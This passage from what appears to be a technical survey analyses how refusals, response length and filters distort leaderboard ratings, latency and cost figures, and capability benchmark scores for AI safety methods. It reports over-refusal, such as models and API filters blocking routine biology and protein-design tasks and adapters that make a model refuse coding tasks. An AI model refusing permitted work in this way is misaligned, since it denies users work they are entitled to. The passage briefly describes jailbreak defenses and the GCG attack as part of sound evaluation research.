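Style control began as an optional view and is now the default for text. The switch probably came in mid-2025, but the exact date is uncertain because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which starts in July 2025, has no entry for it. A copy of the leaderboard dated June 12, 2025, in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), still has the style-controlled rank in a separate column. According to the changelog, the new leaderboard for search models went back to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" on August 26 because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, labels the text ranking of October 28, 2026 as "style control, default view".

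The regression has also gained features unrelated to style. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles and found two new biases in the votes. Voters favored the model on the left, and they also favored models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Since May 2026, the regression for the text, vision, search and document rankings has included a feature for each bias.

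An Arena comparison from before mid-2025 may use plain ratings, while a recent one probably uses style-controlled ratings. A safety paper that cites an "Arena score" should state which kind it uses.

### One length coefficient or one per model

Arena estimates one length coefficient from all models' battles, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model. No published study appears to have compared how the two handle refusals, so the following comparison is an inference from their formulas.

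This example reuses the invented model from the section on length-controlled win rates, which refuses 20% of prompts with 20-token replies. Its refusals win 2% of comparisons and its real answers win 50%, against a baseline whose answers are 400 tokens long. For Arena's method, the example assumes that the length feature has a standard deviation of 0.3 and that its coefficient is fixed at 0.249, because one model barely affects it. The example leaves out formatting because its coefficients are small.

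| Length of the model's real answers | Raw win rate | One coefficient per model, no regularization | Shared coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 tokens | 40.4% | 99.6% | 45.7% |
| 400 tokens | 40.4% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| 480 tokens | 40.4% | 23.9% | 42.2% |

The last two columns give the estimated win rate at equal length. In the middle row, the model's own coefficient accounts for the entire loss from refusals, while the shared coefficient accounts for roughly a third. Given voters' general preference for length, a 20-token response from an equally strong model would be expected to win about 32% of the time. Refusals win only 2%, so the regression attributes the rest of the loss to the model's strength. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4 instead of 0.3, the middle estimate would be about 45% or 43%.

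AlpacaEval's regularization narrows the gap and might close it in the middle row. But the shared coefficient has an advantage regardless of regularization, because a model's own refusals hardly affect the size of its correction. The shared coefficient also corrects a model at the same rate before and after safety training, which AlpacaEval's regression may not do.

Sharing one length coefficient across all comparisons also has drawbacks. The coefficient measures the average effect of length, which can differ by task, as the search results show. Refusals also raise the coefficient, because they are short and usually lose. This makes voters' preference for length seem somewhat stronger than it is when they compare two real answers, so the correction may lower verbose models' scores slightly too much.

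LMSYS mentions that the regression could also include words associated with refusal as a feature. The regression would then attribute most of the loss from refusing to that feature, and the rating would estimate how good a model is when it answers. That rating could help a researcher who wants to know whether safety training damaged the answers, but it would hide the refusals from a customer choosing a model.

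### How voters treat refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) is the largest study of refusals in these votes. It uses the 49,938 battles, out of 57,477, that consist of one prompt and two responses. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was 88% accurate on held-out examples. The classifier distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite limits such as a lack of live data. A response that raises such a concern but still attempts the task counts as a disclaimer.

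| Type of response | Share of responses | Win | Loss | Tie | Win against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals almost never beat a normal answer. They often tie, probably because a prompt that makes one model refuse often makes the other refuse too. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a draw reflects the prompt more than equal ability. A high tie rate is therefore not evidence that voters consider a refusal as good as an answer.

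Pasch also ran regressions that control for response length, similarity to the prompt and the identity of both models. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21. One standard deviation of extra length raised the chance by only 8 points. This supports the inference above that a general length correction leaves most of the refusal penalty in place. However, the 37-point figure is a rough estimate. It exceeds the raw gap of 28 points between normal answers and ethical refusals, probably because the regression adds the effects of the two responses separately and so fits battles between two refusals poorly.

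Voters were slightly more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request looked harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew these refusals. Refusals won 11% of the battles on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. Their win rate reached 15% for illicit requests and 17% for hate, although the hate category contains only 41 refusals. Even a method that refused only harmful requests would lose votes, so a lower win rate does not prove over-refusal.

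The wording of a refusal also affects how people rate it. Among ethical refusals, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, perhaps because longer refusals include an explanation or an alternative. In experiments in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding explanations to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. In experiments in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), partial compliance (general information without actionable details) more than halved negative perceptions compared with flat refusals. Two safety methods with the same refusal rate could therefore get different win rates.

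### Users and LLM judges compared

In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same battles. The AI judges declared far fewer ties than people did, which raises win rates for every kind of response. The table therefore adds a score, calculated from Pasch's figures, that counts each tie as half a win.

| Type of response | Users: win | Users: ties as half | GPT-4o: win | GPT-4o: ties as half | Llama: win | Llama: ties as half |
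|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 51.5% | 46% | 50.5% | 50% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 28.5% | 31% | 40.5% | 27% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 35.5% | 27% | 34.0% | 24% | 28.5% |

Pasch emphasizes that ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o judged as when users did. That ratio exaggerates the disagreement, since ethical refusals lost about half of their battles with either judge (51% with users, 50% with GPT-4o). Many ties with users became wins with GPT-4o. If ties count as half a win, the gap from users is 12 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama.

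People did, however, score ethical refusals below technical ones, while both LLM judges did the reverse. Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests that safety training taught the judges to value ethical refusals. The study did not vary how the judges were trained, so it cannot confirm that cause. It also tested only two judges, both now old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Still, a safety method that causes more refusals may lower an LLM-judged win rate less than a user-judged one, even before any correction for length.

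### Leaving refusals out

Chatbot Arena used to offer a view called "Exclude Refusal", which left out battles that contained a refusal. This is post-treatment conditioning, because safety training changes which battles remain. Both models in a battle answered the same prompt, so each comparison is fair in that respect. But the remaining prompts differ between models, and Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength across all prompts.

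Suppose a cautious model wins 50% of battles on ordinary prompts, which make up 80% of all prompts. The other 20% are sensitive. The model refuses all of these and wins 4% of those battles, though it would win 30% if it answered. Its opponents always answer.

| What the win rate measures | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All battles, as voters saw them | 40.8% |
| Battles without a refusal | 50.0% |
| All battles, if the model had answered everything | 46.0% |

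Excluding refusals overstates this model's ability by 4 points because the model refused the prompts it would have answered worst. If a model's missing answers would instead have been unusually good, the difference between the views would understate how much a developer could gain by removing its refusals.

### What the votes cannot show

Arena randomizes which models a visitor sees but not the length, formatting or refusals in their answers. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is therefore observational and that length may be correlated with quality. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Style control, like other length corrections, can therefore hide a real loss of quality.

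LMSYS planned randomized trials of length and formatting, but no results appear to be public. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, still describes the trials as future work in the copy on Arena's current site. Arena's changelog lists no such trial up to October 26, 2026. The 2026 experiment with one-model chats changed how Arena collects votes but didn't vary the style of the answers. Formatting would be easy to test, since the site could show some visitors an answer with its Markdown and others the same words as plain text. Length is harder to test because changing it usually changes the content.

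Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses the randomness in models' refusals to estimate how refusals affect users. A model that samples its output may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another. Using logs from 15 models, Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, users were about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. The other 6 showed no clear effect. The method assumes that, for prompts with similar content and risk, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's next step.

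Kireyev also notes that Pasch's win rates have no causal adjustment. Pasch's regressions control for the models involved, but a model may refuse the prompts on which its answer would have lost anyway. Kireyev's outcome, whether the user sends another message, is also ambiguous, because a user who does so may be satisfied or may be retrying a refused request. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Kireyev estimates that a refusal had a positive effect of 8.2 points (confidence interval −5.9 to 22.2) and attributes this to users who tried again.

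## Timing and token counts: the latency and cost of safety methods

Unlike votes or verdicts, latency and cost can be measured without judging quality, but they still depend on refusals and response length. Researchers have tried to remove this dependence with ratios such as time per token, but each ratio leaves something out and some add new distortions.

### Where the time and money go

The time to first token has two parts on a busy server: queueing, while the request waits for its turn, and prompt processing, while the model reads the input. The full breakdown is

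latency = queueing + prompt processing + (output tokens × time per token) + safety checks that the user waits for.

Cost has no queueing term, but it includes the input and output tokens of every model call, so a separate filter adds to it.

| Change | Effect on latency | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Fewer output tokens | Lower output cost, same input cost |
| A filter blocks the prompt | Only the filter's time remains | Only the filter call remains |
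| The answer is shorter | Fewer output tokens | Lower output cost |
| The model reasons for longer first | More output tokens, and a later first visible word | Higher output cost |
| A filter checks the prompt and passes it | A delay before the first token | One extra call that reads the prompt |
| A filter checks the finished answer | A delay at the end, and no text until then | One extra call that reads the answer |

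Whether a filter delays the response depends on how the operator runs it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guardrail, which checks each request before the company's AI agent starts work and each response before the user sees it, so both checks add directly to the response time. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a compute-intensive model that assesses content, asynchronously to keep latency low. An asynchronous check doesn't make the user wait, but it costs just as much to run, and harmful text may reach the user before the check finishes.

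### Time per token in SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, proposed a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They first train a copy of the model, the expert, on refusals of harmful requests. For the first two tokens of each response, they then combine the two models' probabilities for a token *x*:

*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) + *α* × [*p*ₑ(*x*) − *p*(*x*)],

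where *p* is the original model's probability, *p*ₑ is the expert's and *α* is 3. They rescale the results to sum to 1. If the expert is more likely to start with "Sorry", the formula makes that word more likely. The original model writes the rest of the response alone, so the extra work is about the same for a short response as for a long one.

Defenses produce answers of different lengths, so Xu and colleagues compared speeds with the average token generation time ratio:

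ATGR = average time per token with the defense / average time per token without it.

The timing test used 10 harmful prompts from each of the paper's six attacks and 20 harmless prompts, so 60 of the 80 prompts were harmful.

| Defense | What it does | ATGR, Vicuna | ATGR, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks prompts with improbable text | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Self-Reminder | Adds a reminder to respond responsibly | 1.01 | 1.01 |
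| ICD | Adds examples of refusals to the prompt | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Retokenization | Splits the prompt into different tokens | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| SafeDecoding | Alters the first two tokens | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Self-Examination | Has the model check its own response | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the prompt first | 1.80 | 2.15 |

The first row is odd because a perplexity filter adds a check and leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot speed up generation. It can only skip generation, by blocking a prompt and returning a fixed refusal.

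The paper's attack results suggest how this could produce 0.88. The filter cut the success rate of one attack, GCG, to zero on both models and left the success rates of the other five exactly as they were. GCG adds strings of improbable text to a prompt, which is what the filter detects. Suppose the filter blocked all 10 GCG prompts and none of the other 70. If every prompt counts equally and a blocked prompt takes almost no time per token, the ratio is about

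(70 × 1 + 10 × 0) / 80 = 0.875,

or 0.88 after rounding.

The main text does not confirm this reconstruction. It does not specify how Xu and colleagues counted blocked prompts, whether they averaged over prompts or tokens, or whether their times include prompt processing. If they divided total time by total tokens, ten short refusals would barely change the ratio. Timing noise could also push a ratio below 1, though it would be a coincidence for both models to come out at 0.88. If the reconstruction is right, the ratio mostly reflects the share of GCG prompts in the test, and the same filter's ratio would be slightly above 1 on traffic without such attacks.

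Xu and colleagues anticipated this problem for Self-Examination, which may replace a response with a template refusal, so they calculated its ATGR from the original response. In the main text, they mention no such rule for the perplexity filter, which returns the same template. The rule keeps short templates out of the ratio, but the ratio then doesn't show how often they occur. On MT-Bench, which scores ordinary conversation from 1 to 10, Self-Examination lowered Llama 2's score from 6.38 to 1.31. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the check often flagged harmless responses. The ATGR of 1.45 therefore reflects the time taken to write and check responses that Self-Examination often discarded.

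ATGR also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. If a response takes a fixed time *f* before the first token and then *t* for each of *n* tokens, its average time per token is

*t* + *f*/*n*.

With the first section's invented values of 0.3 s and 25 ms, the average time per token is 25.75 ms for a 400-token answer and 40 ms for a 20-token refusal. A safety method that only replaced these answers with refusals would look 55% slower on those prompts, even though the responses arrived much sooner. The same effect may explain why Self-Examination and Paraphrase have higher ratios on Llama 2 than on Vicuna. Llama 2 resists most of the attacks even without a defense, so its responses are probably shorter, and the time for an extra model call is spread over fewer tokens.

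*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) instead compares whole response times, subtracting the average without defenses from the average with them. The result is closer to what users experience, but every refusal counts as time saved. For the invented method that refuses 20% of prompts, the extra delay would be −1.1 s.

### Adding token counts and the first token

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, use ATGR together with two further ratios. Their method, Self-Sanitize, monitors a model's internal activity as it writes, interrupts text that would leak private information and has the model rewrite it. The two additions are:

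- ATNR, the number of tokens generated with the method divided by the number without it
- ATLR, the delay before the first token with the method divided by the delay without it

The token count matters because some defenses run a second model in parallel, which saves time but produces more tokens. ATGR alone would therefore understate how much computation these defenses use. Fu and colleagues added the first-token ratio because chat services usually display text as the model generates it, and users notice when the text starts to appear.

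If a researcher sums times and token counts over all requests before dividing, ATGR × ATNR equals the ratio of total generation times, so the product restores the effect of length that ATGR was meant to remove. As with any mean length, an ATNR below 1 can come from shorter answers or from more refusals. ATNR also excludes input tokens, so a filter that reads a long conversation and outputs a single token hardly affects it. It gives a token from a small filter the same weight as a token from a large model.

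ATLR describes only the start of a response. A refusal can start as quickly as an answer, and a pause for rewriting halfway through doesn't affect the ratio. ATLR may also miss a delay in Self-Sanitize, which holds the latest tokens in a cache so that it can withdraw them. Fu and colleagues define the ratio by the first token generated, but the user sees nothing until that token leaves the cache. Holding back 20 tokens at 25 ms each would delay the first visible token by half a second.

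Self-Sanitize increased overhead by 2% and latency by 8%, although the ratio behind each figure is not identified in the main text. The test used 30 malicious queries and at least 50 harmless ones, so at most 38% of the prompts were malicious, compared with 75% in the SafeDecoding test. The two papers' ATGRs are therefore not comparable, even for the same defense.

### When tokens and seconds disagree

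Token counts are easier to reproduce than timings, which depend on hardware, but the two can rank systems in opposite orders. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *AlphaDiana*, which tested harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a Qwen model in the OpenCode harness wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens than the same model answering directly, but took 49.6% longer. A Gemma model in another harness, ZeroClaw, wrote more tokens on a set of science questions but finished sooner.

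Elapsed time includes running tools, scheduling and serving the model, none of which appear in the output token count. Like a harness, a safety method that pauses an agent to check each action could therefore reduce the token count but increase elapsed time.

Zhou and colleagues also divide output tokens by the number of correct answers, which shows when a method saves tokens by failing more often. On another benchmark, OpenCode used 0.6% fewer tokens per attempt than the Gemma model alone but gave 140 correct answers instead of 164, so it used 16.5% more tokens per correct answer.

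Tokens per correct answer can still fall when a model refuses more questions. In the 100-question example from the theory section, the original model got 70 questions right, and the safer version got 60 right and refused 20. If each answer has 400 tokens and each refusal has 20, tokens per correct answer fall from 571 to 540. The safer version looks more efficient because its refusals cut total output by 19%, while correct answers fell by only 14%.

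### Deadlines and busy servers

Some safety methods make a model reason for longer before answering. Papers usually report the gain in quality and the added latency in separate columns, which can mislead if late answers are useless. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied this with simulated laboratory decisions. A model had to accept or reject a sample, and if its answer came too late, the system rejected the sample automatically.

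Reasoning before answering improved Claude Haiku 5.5's score by 0.123 when it had 60 seconds to answer, but by only 0.005 when it had 2.1 seconds, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1 point. In a separate test with recorded answers, the model tended to take longest on the decisions where its answer was worth most, which explains part of the loss. At 2.1 seconds, 45% of the reasoned answers were on time, but these gained only 0.05 points on average over automatic rejection, while the late ones would have gained 0.25. Multiplying the on-time share by the average value, within groups of similar decisions, predicted a gain of 0.047, about twice the actual gain of 0.023.

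Barazandeh and colleagues then measured how server load affects waiting times. They ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once. The table shows the averages for answers with reasoning.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |
| From sending to first token | 2.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Generating the answer | 37.3 s | 77.4 s |
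| Total | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Output tokens per answer | 1,359 | 1,430 |
| Tokens per second, each answer | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Tokens per second, whole server | 140 | 438 |
| Valid and on time at 45 s | 79.2% | 1.4% |

Under the heavier load, the answers were only 5% longer but took more than twice as long, while the server's total output tripled. Latency measured on an idle machine, as in many research papers, is therefore a poor guide to latency on a busy service.

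Short responses also took longer to arrive. Answers without reasoning were seven tokens long, about the length of a brief refusal, and their mean arrival time rose from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds, mostly because of the wait before the first token. Even short refusals can therefore be slow on a busy server.

Deadlines can also create refusals. If an operator sends a stock refusal when an answer is late, a method that lengthens reasoning will raise the refusal rate at busy times, even if the model itself doesn't refuse more often.

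### Refusals by the filter and by the model

A refusal costs the operator less if a filter blocks the prompt than if the filter lets it through and the model refuses, especially if the model reasons first.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested a model with a filter in front of it and counted the filter's refusals separately from the model's. The filter's share of the refusals was 0%, 41–45% or 99%, depending on which text it received. A normal results table would have looked the same for all three settings. The 99% setting cannot occur in a deployed system, because in it the evaluation gave the filter a plain version of requests that attackers had disguised.

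The difference in latency can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter takes 0.1 s and the model takes another 10.8 s to reason and refuse. The average refusal takes 10.9 s if the filter catches 0% of the refused requests, 6.0 s if it catches 45% and 0.2 s if it catches 99%. A latency test in the unrealistic setting would make the filter appear to save far more time than it could in use.

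A researcher can count a filter's refusals separately from the model's own without running a new experiment. The filter returns a fixed message, so the researcher can find its refusals in the stored responses by exact match and use a judge to find the model's.

### The overhead of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed side metrics for Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes several versions, and its best-known figures come from more than one of them. Outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype, and none of their reports contained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

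A later version, trained to block questions about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Its safety result comes from automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

The 23.7% is a calculation, not a timing. The researchers sampled 1,000 inputs and outputs from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 and 607 tokens, and applied Anthropic's public prices. One classifier reads the input and the other reads the output, and together they produce at most one token. The overhead is therefore approximately

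*c*(*N* + *M*) / (*pN* + *qM*),

where *N* and *M* are the numbers of input and output tokens, *c* is the classifiers' price per input token, and *p* and *q* are the main model's input and output prices.

The overhead in this formula depends heavily on traffic. With invented prices of *p* = 1, *q* = 5 and *c* = 0.25, it is 22% for the Claude.ai averages but only 6% for 200-token prompts with 600-token answers. In the second case, most of the cost comes from generating the answers, which the classifiers only read. The calculation assumes that the model answers every prompt, so it includes no savings from blocked ones.

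The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, works in two stages. A probe, a very cheap classifier that reuses the model's internal activity, monitors every conversation. It passes suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The paper compares four systems:

| System | Compute relative to the previous generation | Refusals on production traffic |
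|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for input and output together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the older classifiers, not to the model they protect. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% overhead relative to the model on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, so the two headline figures refer to different traffic. The system ran in shadow mode, scoring real conversations without blocking them. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the true over-refusal rate could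 be lower.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about 32% from the previous generation's rate, which the table lists as 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The main text gives the dates and model only for the final system's traffic, so differences this small may partly reflect differences in who was using Claude when each system was measured.

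A two-stage system also costs more when more conversations look suspicious. In the version without the probe, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's cost per conversation is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. If the first classifier passed on half of all conversations, as it might during an attack, the average would be 0.83. The final system passes on 5.5% of ordinary traffic, and because its probe costs almost nothing, doubling that share would nearly double its overhead.

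### Measuring latency and cost for real traffic

A researcher can avoid most of these problems without a new metric, by keeping different kinds of requests apart until the last step:

1. Collect one set of harmless prompts that resembles everyday use and one set of harmful prompts. Run both with and without the safety method, using the same token limit and a realistic server load.
2. For each request, record the time until the user sees the first token, the total time, and the input and output tokens of every model call.
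3. Label each response as an answer, a refusal by the model or a block by a filter.
4. Report the share, mean latency and mean cost of each kind of response, separately for harmless and harmful prompts.
5. To find out whether answers themselves became slower, compare only prompts that the model answers both with and without the method.
6. Weight the results by the traffic the operator expects.

For two kinds of prompts, the weighted mean latency is

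Σ *s* × [(1 − *r*) × *A* + *r* × *R*],

where *s* is a kind's share of traffic, *r* is its refusal rate, and *A* and *R* are the mean times for answers and refusals. The same formula works for cost.

In an invented example, answers take 10 s without a safety method and 11 s with it, while refusals take 1 s either way. The method raises the refusal rate from 0% to 2% on harmless prompts and from 50% to 90% on harmful ones.

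| | Without the method | With the method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 10.0 s | 10.8 s | +8% |
| Harmful prompts | 5.5 s | 2.0 s | −64% |
| Mix with 75% harmful prompts | 6.6 s | 4.2 s | −37% |
| Mix with 1% harmful prompts | 10.0 s | 10.7 s | +8% |

The method appears to make the model more than a third faster when the proportion of harmful prompts is the same as in the SafeDecoding test, but an operator whose users rarely send harmful prompts would find the model 8% slower.

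## Benchmark experiments: refusals and changed formats in capability scores

Refusals shorten a model's average response time but lower its capability score. The size of the drop depends on the benchmark software, because some scoring methods count every refusal as a wrong answer and others don't detect refusals.

### From text to score

Most benchmarks that score written answers follow the same steps:

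1. The software puts a question into a prompt, often with formatting instructions or a few worked examples.
2. The model generates text until it finishes or reaches a token limit.
3. A script extracts the answer, such as a letter, a number or a block of code.
4. The software compares the answer with the key, or runs the code against tests.
5. The score is the share of items that pass.

Software can score a multiple-choice benchmark without having the model write out a reply. On MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, it can check how likely the model is to start its reply with A, B, C or D, and take the most likely letter as the answer. This takes little compute and always yields an answer, even if the model would have refused.

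| What the model would write | Score from the written answer | Score from letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Wrong | Right if the likeliest letter happens to be right |
| "Sure" or a disclaimer, then the right answer | Wrong if the script reads only the start | Wrong if the likeliest letter differs from the answer that follows |
| The right option without its letter | Wrong if the script looks for a letter | Wrong if the likeliest letter differs from that option |
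| Reasoning that hits the token limit | Wrong | Unaffected by the limit |

A model that refused every MMLU question would score 0% on its written answers, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Its score from letter probabilities could stay the same as before safety training. Two papers could therefore test the same safety method on the same benchmark, with one reporting a collapse and the other no change.

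Token limits can matter just as much. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on fifteen models. In one test, a model argues for a wrong answer in a debate, and they capped each message at 512 tokens. When they removed the cap, the test's reliability rose from 0.74 to 0.93, and the new ranking of models correlated at only 0.21 with the old one. Some of the difference between the rankings is noise, since repeated runs with the cap also agreed poorly with each other.

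### When the first token and the written answer disagree

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's most likely first letter with the answer it then wrote. The table shows the results for five models on MMLU.

| Model | Questions on which the two disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
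| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For the smallest Llama, the two methods disagree on half of the questions, but their accuracies differ by only six points. Many disagreements are between two wrong answers, and others cancel out. Similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence that the two methods measure the same answers.

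The same model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject. Its written answers scored zero there, while the first-letter method still produced a letter for each question. Written answers nevertheless scored higher on MMLU as a whole, so using the first-letter method can raise one subject's score while lowering the total.

Worked examples in the prompt can also distort the first letter. On opinion survey questions, Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample question with the reply "Answer: C". C was then the model's most likely first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more stable than first letters under small changes to the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose written answers and first letters usually matched.

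Written answers have to be interpreted by a script, which can misclassify them. On the survey questions, where refusals were common, simple string matching classified only 55% of responses correctly. A small language model trained on 80 hand-labelled responses classified 96% correctly, and one trained on 1,000 classified 99% correctly. Labelling 80 responses takes an hour or two, so errors from a poor extraction script are avoidable.

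These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Disagreement shrank as the Llama models got larger, so it is probably less common in current models. But researchers still use letter probabilities, including in tests of new safety methods.

### A pattern that scoring may partly explain

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons that make a model follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have. The training data were synthetic stories and conversations. The researchers also trained control add-ons on similar texts about careful work, with no ethical content, and subtracted them to remove the changes in tone and format that both kinds of training cause.

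The experiments used two types of add-on. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, changes some of the model's weights slightly. A ReLU steer adds learned directions to the model's internal activity as it writes. The table shows the change in points for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over three training runs.

| Add-on | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (math) | BigCodeBench (coding) | BFCL (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 73.8 | 96.2 | 45.8 | 78.3 |
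| LoRA, control subtracted | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |
| ReLU steer, control subtracted | −2.9 | −4.6 | −7.7 | −13.1 |
| LoRA, control only | −2.9 | 0.0 | −6.6 | −9.8 |
| ReLU steer, control only | −4.7 | −1.7 | −8.4 | −33.4 |

The model seems to keep its knowledge and mathematical ability but get worse at coding and tool use. However, the two benchmarks with large losses, BigCodeBench and BFCL, are also the strictest of the four about what the model writes. BigCodeBench requires a program that passes every test, and BFCL requires a function call with the right name and arguments. GSM8K needs only a final number. The software read MMLU answers from letter probabilities, so a refusal or an untidy reply could not directly lower the score.

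A changed output format probably explains part of the tool-use loss. The control steer lowered the score by 33.4 points, even though its training texts had nothing to do with values. Refusals are an unlikely cause, because this steer made the model refuse harmless but alarming prompts much less often. The loss was also 33.4 points in all three training runs, which would be a strange coincidence if each run had damaged the model's skill separately. The model may have stopped producing calls that the software could read. It would still have scored some points, because BFCL also gives credit for making no call when no function fits. Lowet and Kurzeja do not test this explanation, but subtracting the control reduced the constitutional steer's tool-use loss from 28.6 to 13.1 points.

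The LoRA's coding loss is different because most of it came from the constitutional texts. The control alone lowered the score by 6.6 points, and subtracting that still left a loss of 20.8 points. Refusals may have contributed. LoRAs trained directly on the chat version of the model often refused coding tasks outright, while the LoRAs in the table, which were trained on the base version and then transferred, often complied. The paper doesn't report how often they complied or how many answers were unreadable, so we don't know how much of the loss came from refusals, changed formats or lost ability. Counting refusals and invalid calls in the stored outputs would narrow this down without a new experiment.

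Scoring written text does not always produce a large loss, as the GSM8K results show, although 200 questions are too few to rule out a drop of several points. On the same benchmark, one steered model from another family reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, and Lowet and Kurzeja left its score out. Had they counted the truncated answers as wrong, steering would have appeared to destroy the model's arithmetic.

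### Refusals on legitimate biology tasks

Ordinary biology often sounds dangerous, which is rare in school mathematics. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a biological hazard hidden in attached data. In one routine task, the model must provide peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The researchers ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times on every task.

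Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more tasks of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals mostly followed alarming words in the request. They caution that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so some developers may want their models to refuse some of them. Such refusals may be good policy, but they would lower a score for biological skill.

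Most refusals came from filters in the providers' application programming interfaces (APIs), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused 4%. The model never received the blocked tasks, so it refused about 7% of the tasks that reached it (4 of every 60). Nobody knows how many of the blocked tasks it would have refused.

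In May 2026, the biology benchmark *RefusalBench* (not the 2025 benchmark of the same name) tested 19 models on requests for help with protein design. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. Each set repeats one task with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target protein, where dual-use means the knowledge could also be used to cause harm.

| Model | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | Refused, all prompts |
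|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% |
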